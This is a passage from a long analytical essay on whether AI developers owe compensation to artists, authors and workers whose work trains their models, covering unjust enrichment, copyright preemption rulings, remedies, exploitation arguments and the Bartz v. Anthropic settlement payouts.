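They also think their approach avoids the problem of measuring what each work contributed. Dr Alice charges for her treatment, not for its results. So a creator would only have to show that her work was available to developers who had an interest in it, not that it improved the model or even that they used it.

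Being available should not be enough to entitle someone to payment. Alice gets paid because she treated Bob, and an equally willing doctor on the next corner gets nothing. Otherwise, the developer would have to pay illustrators whose portfolios no crawler had visited. A contributor should at least have to show that her work was in the training set. That is much easier than showing how it affected the model, though developers' vague summaries of their training data make even that difficult.

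A deeper problem with the comparison is that Alice did something for Bob that she wouldn't otherwise have done, whereas Ana drew her pictures for clients years earlier, and training took none of her time. In that respect Ana is more like the homeowner, who wanted the cameras anyway. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would reply that the homeowner knew about her neighbours and Ana didn't know about image generators. But suppose the homeowner believed the houses next door were empty. She couldn't have waived payment from neighbours she didn't know she had, yet it seems wrong for them to owe her part of the cost. So waiver can't be the whole reason neighbours don't have to pay.

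Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan acknowledge that judgments about waiver depend partly on policy. Courts make Bob pay because society wants doctors to stop and help, and he can't agree to a fee while he is unconscious. The case for paying Ana would similarly depend on whether paying her would help produce something society wants and wouldn't otherwise get.

### Can a gain be unjust if the conduct wasn't?

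Li and Lee think unauthorised training is wrong in a way that copyright and privacy law don't cover. Courts applying those laws examine what the developer did, such as copying a protected work or misusing personal information, whereas in an unjust enrichment case they examine the benefit the developer gained. Li and Lee say an unjust enrichment claim could let creators recover money without proving that training is illegal, and let developers pay without admitting that it is.

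Frank's case shows that a gain can be unjust even when the recipient is innocent. But Frank shouldn't keep the money because the bank never meant to pay him. The only comparable fact in the developer's case is that Ana didn't consent, which matters only if the developer needed her consent. A newspaper can review a novel without the novelist's consent and keep whatever the review earns. Li and Lee treat the missing consent as clear proof of injustice, but they don't explain why training needs permission when studying at art school doesn't, a question Goetze also had trouble with.

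### Benefits that people release freely

Many businesses, like the café near the theatre, profit from other people's efforts without paying. The American philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar observation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to attack Hart's idea that people who benefit from a joint enterprise owe something to those who keep it going. Nozick imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system, and each day one of the 365 adults plays records, reads the news and tells funny stories. After 138 days it is your turn. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening, but Nozick thinks you still don't have to give up a day. He also says people can't hand you a book you didn't ask for and then take your money to pay for it.

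This is convincing about the loudspeakers, which reach everyone on the street whether they like it or not. It is much less convincing for a developer that sent out crawlers to fetch the pictures, because asking someone to pay for what they sought out doesn't force a purchase on them. Still, people can seek out a benefit without owing anything for it, like the engineer who earned a promotion with help from a blog post about Rust.

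The US Supreme Court considered a less sympathetic version of this in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). During the First World War, Britain and France barred International News Service (INS), a news agency, from using their cables to send reports home. INS copied war news gathered by its rival, the Associated Press, from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions, and telegraphed it to its customers. Because of the time difference, those in the west could print the news as early as the Associated Press's members there. The majority held that INS was trying to reap where it had not sown, and upheld an order barring it from copying the news until the news had lost its commercial value.

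Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He thought knowledge and ideas, once someone has voluntarily communicated them to others, are generally "free as the air to common use". In his view, something isn't property just because it cost money to produce and is worth money to others. A firm that follows a pioneer into a new market profits from the pioneer's work, and the law encourages it to do so. Brandeis granted that using other people's knowledge for profit, without payment or even acknowledgment, might offend a finer sense of propriety. But he thought courts were badly placed to work out the limits of a new right and should leave that to legislatures.

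Brandeis was right to reject a general rule against reaping where one hasn't sown. Such a rule would forbid opening a second pizzeria in a town, and it would forbid Ana from using what she learned from illustrators she never paid. The majority's rule was narrower. It bound competitors but not ordinary readers, and it protected the reports that the Associated Press was selling, while they were still fresh. A chatbot that paraphrases this morning's newspaper for people who would otherwise have bought it comes close to what INS did. An image system that has learned from a billion pictures how shadows fall on a face does not, even though it competes with Ana.

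In "On Owning Information" (1992), the American legal scholar Wendy Gordon tries to work out when the majority's instinct is sound. She calls it the restitutionary impulse and warns that no culture could survive if people always acted on it, since all education relies on the unpaid efforts of earlier generations. She finds limits in restitution law, where courts generally reject claims from people who confer benefits uninvited and are reluctant to make anyone pay for something they didn't choose. For information, she proposes a narrow claim against what she calls malcompetitive copying, where free copying would leave people with too little reason to produce the original.

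For example, a mapmaker could spend $60 surveying a town and sell $100 worth of maps. If a rival copies the map and takes half the sales, the mapmaker loses $10 and the rival earns $50. Both firms would rather copy than survey, so nobody makes a map. Both could do better under a rule that made copiers pay.

A developer looks like a good defendant by some of Gordon's standards, because it chose the pictures and Ana didn't force them on anyone. But Ana's clients had already paid for her drawings, so she had enough reason to make them. Competition from the system discourages her from drawing more, though it would be just as strong if the developer had trained the system on other people's pictures. Gordon's argument better fits a reference website whose writers depend on visitors, if an AI company uses its pages to answer those visitors' questions.

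### How American courts have treated these claims

American claimants have another difficulty, because unjust enrichment is state law and the federal Copyright Act can displace, or "preempt", state claims. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) explains on his blog that the act preempts a state claim if it concerns a kind of work that copyright covers, such as a book or a picture, and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright gives. A claim can survive if it depends on an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

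Most judges in AI cases have found no such element. In 2024 federal judges in California dismissed claims over training against GitHub, which runs an AI coding assistant, and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Li and Lee describe another approach from that year, in which David Millette sued OpenAI for unjust enrichment without mentioning copyright infringement. That seems unlikely to help, since the test depends on what the claim is about. In March 2025 YouTube creators suing OpenAI stopped defending their unjust enrichment claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). That December a New York judge, Sidney Stein, dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had enriched itself by training on its articles.

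Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that since training isn't copying, a claim about training can't be equivalent to a copyright claim. They cite a 2022 appeal that the lyrics website Genius lost to Google, but in which the court seemed to them to leave room for a better-worded claim about wasted labour and investment. The Ziff Davis ruling is discouraging for them, because that claim was about training too. Another difficulty is that copyright law covers the claim if it is really about the copies a developer makes in order to train, and if training uses nothing that copyright protects, a judge may conclude that Congress meant to leave it unrestricted.

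The discussion site Reddit has done better with its 2025 suit against Anthropic, filed in a California state court for breach of contract and unjust enrichment, among other things. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, but in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), a law firm's summary, she found that Reddit was complaining about more than copying, since it alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, broken the site's terms and misrepresented whether it was complying with them.

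Four months later Reddit lost on the same point in New York. It had accused SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search company, of collecting Reddit posts by evading the system that keeps bots out of Google's search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge let most of the evasion claims go ahead under a separate federal law but dismissed the unjust enrichment claim as preempted. In his view, that claim was still about copying, even if the companies had evaded the system.

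These rulings conflict less than they seem to. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) in the Anthropic case distinguishes complete preemption, which determines whether a case belongs in federal court, from ordinary preemption, which is a defence. Thompson was deciding where the case belonged, so Anthropic could still raise the defence in state court. It did so in August 2026. Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reported that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

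Even if Reddit wins, the people who wrote the posts may not get any money. The extra elements in its case are mainly the website's own terms of use and technical barriers. An illustrator whose drawings a crawler copied from a client's site has neither.

Contributors may have a better chance outside the United States. Li and Lee say that most other common-law countries have no comparable rule, and that English law allows an unjust enrichment claim alongside a copyright claim. Canadian publishers, including the Toronto Star, have made such a claim against OpenAI in Ontario. To win such a case, contributors would still have to explain why the gain is unjust.

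### A reasonable fee or the profit

Suppose a court does find a developer's gain unjust. In an invented example, the developer trained an image system on 500 pictures by each of 1,000 illustrators, including Ana and Chloe. Illustrators who license pictures for training usually charge $2 per picture. The system made $10 million in profit, but would have made only $6 million if the developer had used out-of-copyright paintings instead.

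| What the developer hands over | Each illustrator gets | All 1,000 get | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable fee | $1,000 | $1 million | $9 million |
| The profit due to the illustrators' pictures | $4,000 | $4 million | $6 million |
| The whole profit | $10,000 | $10 million | Nothing |

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would have developers pay a fee rather than surrender their profits. The fee would be the price the parties would have agreed on, and a developer would never have agreed to a price that made the project pointless. They think surrender of profit should be reserved for wrongful enrichment. Li and Lee are more sympathetic to that remedy, and count it as an advantage of restitution that a claimant can recover more than she lost.

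The right amount depends on what the developer did wrong. If its only wrong was failing to ask, we should compare what happened with what would have happened if it had asked. It would have paid $1 million for licences, so it gained $1 million by not asking. If the wrong was using the pictures at all, perhaps because the illustrators had refused, we should compare the outcome with a system trained on old paintings, and the gain is $4 million. Taking the whole $10 million would also take what the developer earned from its engineers' work and from pictures that anybody may use, so it would punish the developer as well as return the gain.

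The $2 price also depends on whether the illustrators bargain separately or together. As with the Shapley values, they would get very little if they bargained one at a time, but together they could ask for nearly $4 million, so a court has to decide which negotiation to assume.

Having to pay a fee afterwards gives developers little reason to ask first. If only 100 of the 1,000 illustrators sue, the developer pays $100,000 for pictures that would have cost $1 million to license. Even at $4,000 each, it would pay only $400,000. To deter the developer, a court would need to hear a case on behalf of all the illustrators or make it pay more than it gained. But an order to surrender profits gives illustrators nothing if the system has lost money, while a fee is owed whether or not the business succeeds, just as Frank saved the cost of hiring a van even if his furniture business failed.

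A fee is the better remedy for large-scale pretraining, because most contributors would probably have accepted a modest price. Making developers give up their profits is appropriate when they knew they had no right to the material or ignored a refusal.

### Does Chloe have a claim?

Chloe kept all her clients, so she has no lost income to recover. Having no loss matters less for restitution than for damages, as the case of the neighbour's van shows. In Kentucky, a man named Edwards found a cave with its entrance on his land and charged tourists to see it. About a third of the cave turned out to be under the land of his neighbour Lee, who had no entrance of his own and couldn't have shown it to anyone. In 1936 the state's highest court still awarded Lee's estate a share of the profits.

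Lee's estate won because that part of the cave belonged to him. Chloe would have a similar claim if training on her work infringed her copyright, or if she had some other right to refuse it. Without such a right, her only complaint is that the developer profited from something she made, and the theatre could make the same complaint about the café. The law of unjust enrichment can determine how much a developer should hand over, even to someone who lost nothing, but it doesn't give Chloe the right she needs to make a claim.

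If Chloe has a claim, it is as large as Ana's, because they each supplied 500 pictures and the developer gained equally from both sets. Yet Ana lost her living to a system built partly from her own drawings. A remedy based only on the developer's gain can't account for that, though Ana may well think it is the worst part of what happened to her.

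## Is it worse to be replaced by a system built from one's own work?

Ana and Ben lost the same commissions and suffered the same financial harm, but many people will feel that something worse happened to Ana because her own drawings helped train the system. The arguments about consent, desert and enrichment don't explain this feeling, because Chloe, who lost nothing, could make them too. Ana needs a reason why losing commissions is a greater wrong when her own drawings helped cause the loss.

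### If the developer had left her drawings out

Ana might say that the developer caused her loss by using her work, whereas it only competed with Ben. The usual test of such a claim compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had not used her work. By this test, using her drawings cost her no income, because the system would have been just as good without them.

The test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a poisoner puts two fatal doses in a man's tea, either dose alone would have killed him, but that does not excuse the poisoner. Likewise, the developer cannot excuse its use of Ana's drawings by saying that everyone else's would have been enough. So it is fairer to ask what would have happened if the developer had used nobody's work without permission. It might have built a worse system, or the same one several years later, and Ana would have kept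 her clients for longer.

But Ben would have kept his for longer too. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a finding that image generators reduced the number of image-creation jobs in online freelance markets by 17%. Clients don't check whose pictures trained a system, so there is no reason to think the fall spared illustrators whose work was not used in training.

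Ana does have one advantage over Ben. Courts generally let the victim of a wrong recover the resulting losses, but turn away most bystanders. If a careless driver wrecks a factory's generator, the factory can claim for lost production, but the café where its workers eat lunch usually can't claim for lost business. If training without permission wronged illustrators, Ana is a victim and Ben is a bystander. However, courts draw this line largely to prevent an endless number of claims, and the café's losses are as real as the factory's. Ana would also have to claim as part of a group, because the use of her work, by itself, made no difference to her income.

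Fine-tuning on one person's pictures gives a different answer:

| What the developer might have left out | Would the artist have kept more work? | Would Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's 500 drawings, from pretraining | No | No |
| Every picture used without permission, from pretraining | Perhaps, for a while | Perhaps, for a while |
| Hollie Mengert's 32 pictures, from the model fine-tuned on them | Yes, if any client used the model instead of hiring her | No |

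### Fine-tuning on a single author's books

An American judge has proposed much the same test. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by 13 authors, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that a flood of AI-written books could harm the market for human ones. He indicated that authors should show how the threat to their books would differ if developers were not allowed to copy them. He also guessed that established authors with loyal readers would face little competition from AI, and that the harm would fall on newcomers.

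*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides evidence against that guess. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes $75 a passage to write up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Together, the writers produced three passages for each of 50 authors. They had 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

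For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also bought the complete works as e-books and cut them into short passages. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the passages that the human writers had to imitate from this training.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then made 10,920 judgments comparing human and AI passages, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often participants chose the AI passage. The researchers reported the figures for fine-tuned models, and those for prompted models are approximate conversions of the researchers' odds ratios.

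| Who judged, and what they judged | Model given instructions only | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and how much an author had written made no visible difference. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81. The trained writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the model's raw text would still need a good deal of steering and editing to become a novel.

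Writers imitating Han Kang wrote the human passages, so the study doesn't show that readers would choose a machine's writing over her next book. A 450-word passage also has no plot to sustain, and people may feel differently about a book when they know a machine wrote it. The prompted models had also seen samples of each author's work, so their results don't show how a model would perform if nobody had copied the books. Still, the large gap between the two columns is a rough measure of what one author's collected works add.

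General readers thought even the passages by models given only instructions were slightly better written than the human ones. A novelist without a distinctive voice may therefore lose readers to a general model whether or not it was trained on her books, which puts her in Ana's position. An author with a distinctive voice has more reason to say that her own books made the difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues make a similar distinction in law. They think fine-tuning on one author to imitate her shouldn't count as fair use, but that general models have a stronger fair use argument, particularly if developers stop them from imitating individuals.

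However, human imitators also take readers from the authors they study, and that alone doesn't wrong those authors. So the causal argument has to be combined with one of the earlier ones. If it was wrong to use Mengert's pictures without asking her, she can claim the commissions she lost as well as the missing fee, because those losses resulted from that wrong. Ana can claim at most the missing fee.

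### Helping in one's own replacement

Even if the use of her drawings made no difference to her income, Ana could object to having been made to help build the system that replaced her. Guards who force a condemned man to dig his own grave do something worse than guards who dig it themselves, even though he dies at the same time either way. So a wrong can be greater even when the loss is the same.

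The digging is so cruel because the guards make the man work towards his own death. If they dug the grave themselves with a spade from his shed, that would be an insult, but a smaller one. Ana's case is closer to the second, because the crawler took finished drawings. She did no work on the system, so she has no reason to feel like an accomplice.

She may feel awful anyway, but so do people whose work nobody used. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a follow-up to the fine-tuning study, describes how expert readers reacted when they learned that they had preferred AI passages to human ones. The models had been trained on other people's books, but some writers were still deeply shaken, and many began to say that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention rather than in the quality of the text.

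Employees can come much closer to helping build their own replacements. When Meta began recording its American staff to train AI agents, its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told them there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop" (The Next Web, *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*). Two days after the recording began, Meta announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, and it made the cuts on 20 May (Token Runner, *Teaching AI to Do Your Job*, 2026). The recordings can hardly have replaced anybody in a month. But those who stayed had to help teach a system meant to do much of their work, and some feared it would eventually help eliminate their jobs (Entrepreneur, *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*).

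Michelle (2026) reports in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* that some workers are withholding expertise, even from colleagues, for fear that their company will use it to train AI. That makes sense as self-defence, though it hurts colleagues who need the advice. An employee whose mouse movements are recorded can't withhold them unless she stops working.

A Meta employee can object that she was compelled to help train the system, a complaint that a worker displaced by an ordinary machine doesn't have. She can ask for a real choice about taking part. A larger payment for losing her job wouldn't fix the compulsion, and a colleague whom Meta never recorded needs redundancy pay just as much.

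### What counts as exploitation

Artists and workers often say that AI companies exploit them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave a leading definition in *Exploitation* (1996), writing that one person exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them. Cohen defined the word in much the same way when he distinguished exploitation from bad luck. Wertheimer stressed that the exploited person may consent to the deal and gain from it.

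In an English case from 1903, a sailing ship called the *Port Caledonia* was dragging its anchors towards another vessel in a gale, and the captain of a tug refused to help for less than £1,000. The ship's master agreed, and was far better off paying than drifting. A court later cut the fee to £200, because the tug's captain had used the danger to get a price that nobody would otherwise have paid. Wertheimer thought that a fair price is roughly what the parties would agree to in a competitive market, where neither can profit from the other's special weakness.

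By this definition, the developer may well have exploited Ana. An illustrator has to show her work publicly to find clients, and the developer took advantage of this to get for free what it would otherwise have had to license. But the only unfair part is that it didn't pay her a licence fee at the competitive price. The developer exploited Chloe just as much, and Ana's lost commissions still don't count.

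One could reply that a fair price should include the lost commissions. A locksmith who teaches his trade to someone planning to open a shop across the road will charge for more than his time, because he expects to lose customers. Perhaps illustrators would also have charged for the work they expected to lose.

An illustrator bargaining alone couldn't have obtained a price that covered the work she would lose to the system. Suppose a developer needs drawings from any 400 of 1,000 illustrators, and the finished system will cost every illustrator $10,000 in lost work, whether or not she sold it drawings. The developer offers each of them $50. Refusing saves an illustrator's income only if it leaves the developer one seller short, which is very unlikely. Otherwise she loses the $10,000 anyway and goes without the $50. So it makes sense for her to accept, and the developer soon has its 400 sellers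 for a total of $20,000, while the illustrators lose $10 million in work. If they had bargained together, they would have refused anything less than $10 million.

Nobody in this story lied or forced anyone to sign. By Wertheimer's standard the price may be fair, since $50 is what competition among the sellers produces. That seems like a weakness in the standard, because the sale harms people in a way the price doesn't reflect. The developer is a bit like a factory that pays a fair price for one small field and then fills the whole valley with smoke.

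Ben has that complaint too. He sold nothing and lost $10,000, while an illustrator who sold is $50 better off than he is. Hazra and colleagues call AI firms extractive, the term economists use for institutions that concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, but that concentration is as bad for Ben as for Ana. Exploitation in the narrower sense gives Ana a special claim, but only to a small fee. If exploitation also includes the lost commissions, everyone who lost commissions can claim to have been exploited.

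### The best support agents

Contributors and their competitors can also work for the same employer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Over the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company gave many of them a tool that suggested replies. An AI firm had built the tool by fine-tuning GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on records of support chats and how they turned out. The firm gave extra weight to the best agents' chats so that the tool would pick up skills that are hard to write down, such as when to ask a question or how to calm an angry customer.

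Agents got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. The tool raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled fifth resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

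Less skilled agents also began to write more like the top performers. The tool seems to have passed on what the best agents knew and so left them with little to gain from it.

The agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no records of individual pay, but managers believed the tool might have increased some bonuses. They also warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them.

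This could hurt the people whose chats taught the tool. An agent might resolve three problems an hour when the target is 2.5. If her colleagues catch up with help from a tool trained on chats like hers, and the company raises the target to 3.2, she loses her bonus without doing any worse. Had the tool ignored the best agents' chats, her colleagues might not have caught up. As a group, the top agents therefore have a better causal argument than Ana, although any one agent's chats probably mattered little. The study doesn't show that this happened, and the tool was meant to help agents, not replace them. But the researchers estimate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours.

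Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that a top agent now produces both solved problems and training data, and suggest that it could be important to reward people for the data. Their reason is practical. Top agents accepted more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though the suggestions made their work slightly worse, and if these agents stop finding better answers, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from. A bonus for future chats would address this problem, but it wouldn't pay agents for the chats that had already trained the tool, and an agent who had left the company would get nothing.

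### Does a wage settle it?

The support agents had wages, and an employer normally owns what its staff produce at work. The bargain is even clearer for people who train AI systems for a living. Token Runner quotes a figure from the American programme *60 Minutes* that trainers typically earn $20 to $200 an hour, and Mercor, which recruits them, says it pays out more than $2 million a day. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, calls this a natural change in human work. The economist Daron Acemoglu replies that the systems will replace far more people than will get such jobs. The jobs may not last either. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors and told them that it no longer needed most generalists.

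A radiologist might spend her evenings correcting a model's reading of scans for $150 an hour. She agreed to a fee for this use and could have refused without losing her hospital job, so if the model later replaces her, she has little to complain about that another radiologist doesn't. The other radiologist seems to have the better complaint, because he loses the same job and never got a fee. People usually feel the reverse about Ana and Ben, which suggests that the lack of consent and payment in Ana's case bothers them more than her having contributed.

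A salary is much weaker evidence of agreement. Meta's employees couldn't refuse without giving up their jobs, and most had presumably signed their contracts before anyone proposed the recording. Their pay was for their ordinary work, so it doesn't show what they would have charged to train an agent. Workers with fewer options will find it even harder to name a price. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says that people with the least power in the labour market are often the testing grounds for intrusive data collection (Bussewitz 2026, *As workplace surveillance grows*). Negrón was talking about monitoring in general, but the same people would presumably be the easiest to record for training.

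Employers have long asked staff to train their replacements. Usually nobody minds. A retiring foreman shows the new one how the machines behave, and nobody thinks he is owed a share of the new foreman's wages. The request looks quite different when the company is pushing the worker out. In 2014 Disney told about 250 technology workers that they would lose their jobs, and over the following months some of them had to train their replacements from an outsourcing company. One of them told the *New York Times* that it was humiliating.

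The Disney workers at least knew that their jobs were ending and what the lessons were for, so they could decide whether to stay and teach or leave early. An employer who records staff to build an agent should give them at least as much: notice of what the recording is for, a way to refuse without penalty, and extra pay for agreeing. These are special claims because a colleague the company didn't record can't make them, and they hold even if the agent never works and nobody loses a job.

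It is hard to say how large the extra pay should be. A Disney technician taught one successor, who could fill one post, but an agent that learns a clerk's job from recordings can do it for every employer the clerk might apply to next. That gives her a reason to charge much more than for an ordinary handover. But if hundreds of other clerks are making the same recordings, the employer can do without hers, and she is in the same position as the illustrator with the $50 offer. Clerks who bargained as a group could ask for far more, as actors have done over digital replicas.

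## What have AI companies paid for training material, and who received the money?

AI developers have paid tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to some companies that own large collections of training material. A clerk or an illustrator bargaining alone can't charge much. The price depends partly on what the law lets developers use for free.

### What developers can use without paying

American copyright law has no special rule for AI training, so judges apply fair use. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They have reached different answers, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the question as still unsettled in early November.

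Meta won its case in 2025 because the authors suing it had no evidence that its copying hurt the market for their books, as NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) explains. Other authors with better evidence could still win.

Ross, a legal research company, lost its appeal on 29 September 2026, in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first American appeal ruling on AI training and fair use. Ross built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson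 Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that this wasn't fair use, because Ross used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's system only retrieved existing passages, so the ruling may not extend to chatbots, which write new text. Any damages will go to Thomson Reuters, not to the editors it employed to write the headnotes.

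The next big ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo 2026) puts the number of works at stake at 10.8 million.

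European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training material. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025), the picture agency Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain, and argued instead that Stable Diffusion was itself an illegal copy of its photographs. The High Court in London rejected this argument, finding that the model doesn't store the pictures, but later let Getty appeal on the point. A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine German songs, because they could reproduce the lyrics, and that the European exception for data mining didn't cover this. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

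### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit that three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, brought against Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic staff knowingly downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In 2024 the company hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source. He wrote to major publishers once or twice about licences, let the talks lapse, and bought millions of printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

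Alsup held that training on the authors' books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative", because Anthropic used the books to work out statistical relationships between pieces of text, and the authors didn't allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. They did worry that it would help other people write competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison two days later in the Meta case, because one person with a model can produce far more competing books than a schoolchild can. Chhabria has the stronger argument, though it helps Ben as much as Ana.

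Alsup also allowed the scanning, because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic had paid for and destroyed.

Alsup treated the pirated books differently. Anthropic had kept them as a permanent library, including books it had decided never to train on, and he thought a possible later fair use couldn't excuse taking them. He went further in a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a developer trained on the copies at once and then discarded them. He didn't rest his decision on that rule, though, because Anthropic had kept the books.

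This distinction makes sense in copyright law, but it doesn't reflect whose work contributed to the model. If Anthropic bought a used copy of a novel, scanned it and trained Claude on it, the novelist gets nothing, because authors earn no royalty on second-hand sales. But a novelist whose book was in the pirate library has a claim even if no model was ever trained on it.

Anthropic was due to go to trial over the pirated books in December 2025. In a case like this, American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending on how deliberate the copying was, with a lower minimum for innocent copying. With 482,460 books on the eligible list, Anthropic could have owed from about $360 million to $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book.

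Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's class action settlement in July 2026. Authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the books, she noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million. After those fees and other costs are deducted, each claimed book brings in about $3,127, according to a calculation in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

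In the settlement, Anthropic states that neither of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Alsup had found that parts of them were used to train some models, but those could be models that Anthropic never released. If Anthropic's statement is right, the $1.5 billion pays authors for pirated copies that were not used to train any commercial model, while authors get nothing for the scanned books that were used.

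Besides money, some authors asked for credit in Claude's answers, a licensing scheme and the deletion of models. The judge said these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and authors can still sue over future training and over anything its models produce.

The settlement ended this case, so no appeal court will use it to review Alsup's view of training. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the ruling on training binds only the three authors who sued, because the wider group's claim was about piracy. Two groups of lawyers have appealed over their fees, and one author has appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of some books. A hundred authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. The settlement's administrator nevertheless scheduled the first payments, about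 70% of the total, for the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The rest depends on Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which was due 30 days after its stock market listing that month.

### How authors and publishers split the money

Under the settlement, the author and the publisher can each file a claim for the same book. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* says that neither claim cancels the other and that each side gets half by default. Either side can ask for a different split if the contract supports one, and a court-appointed official settles disputes.

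| A book or chapter | What the author gets | What the publisher gets |
|---|---|---|
| A novel still in print with a trade publisher | $1,564 | $1,564 |
| The same, with two authors | $782 each | $1,564 |
| A self-published book, or one whose rights have returned to the author | $3,127 | Nothing |
| A textbook | Whatever the contract says | Whatever the contract says |
| A chapter in an academic collection, if its author gave up all rights and royalties | Probably nothing | Possibly all of it |
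| A pirated book that nobody registered with the US Copyright Office in time | Nothing | Nothing |
| A book that Anthropic only bought and scanned | Nothing | Nothing |

The row on academic chapters follows an early analysis in Authors Alliance's *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025).

Many authors resent that publishers get half of the money. Bloomsbury has 14,087 books on the list, which would bring it about $21 million. An author's half is still far more than most authors earn as a royalty on a sale, and publishers helped the administrator find the people it owed money to. But some authors lost their payments because their publishers failed to register their books. A book qualified only if someone had registered its copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Publishers often promise to register books and sometimes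 forget. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for payments lost this way.

Graeber told NPR he is due about $3,100 for each of two books. He spent more than two years on the case and turned down other jobs, which he says left him poorer.

### Five licensing deals

Some developers have paid for material before using it, or paid to settle a dispute and keep using it. The parties rarely publish the price, so most of the sums below come from press reports.

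| Seller and buyer | Date and price | What the buyer got | Who had a say | Who got the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
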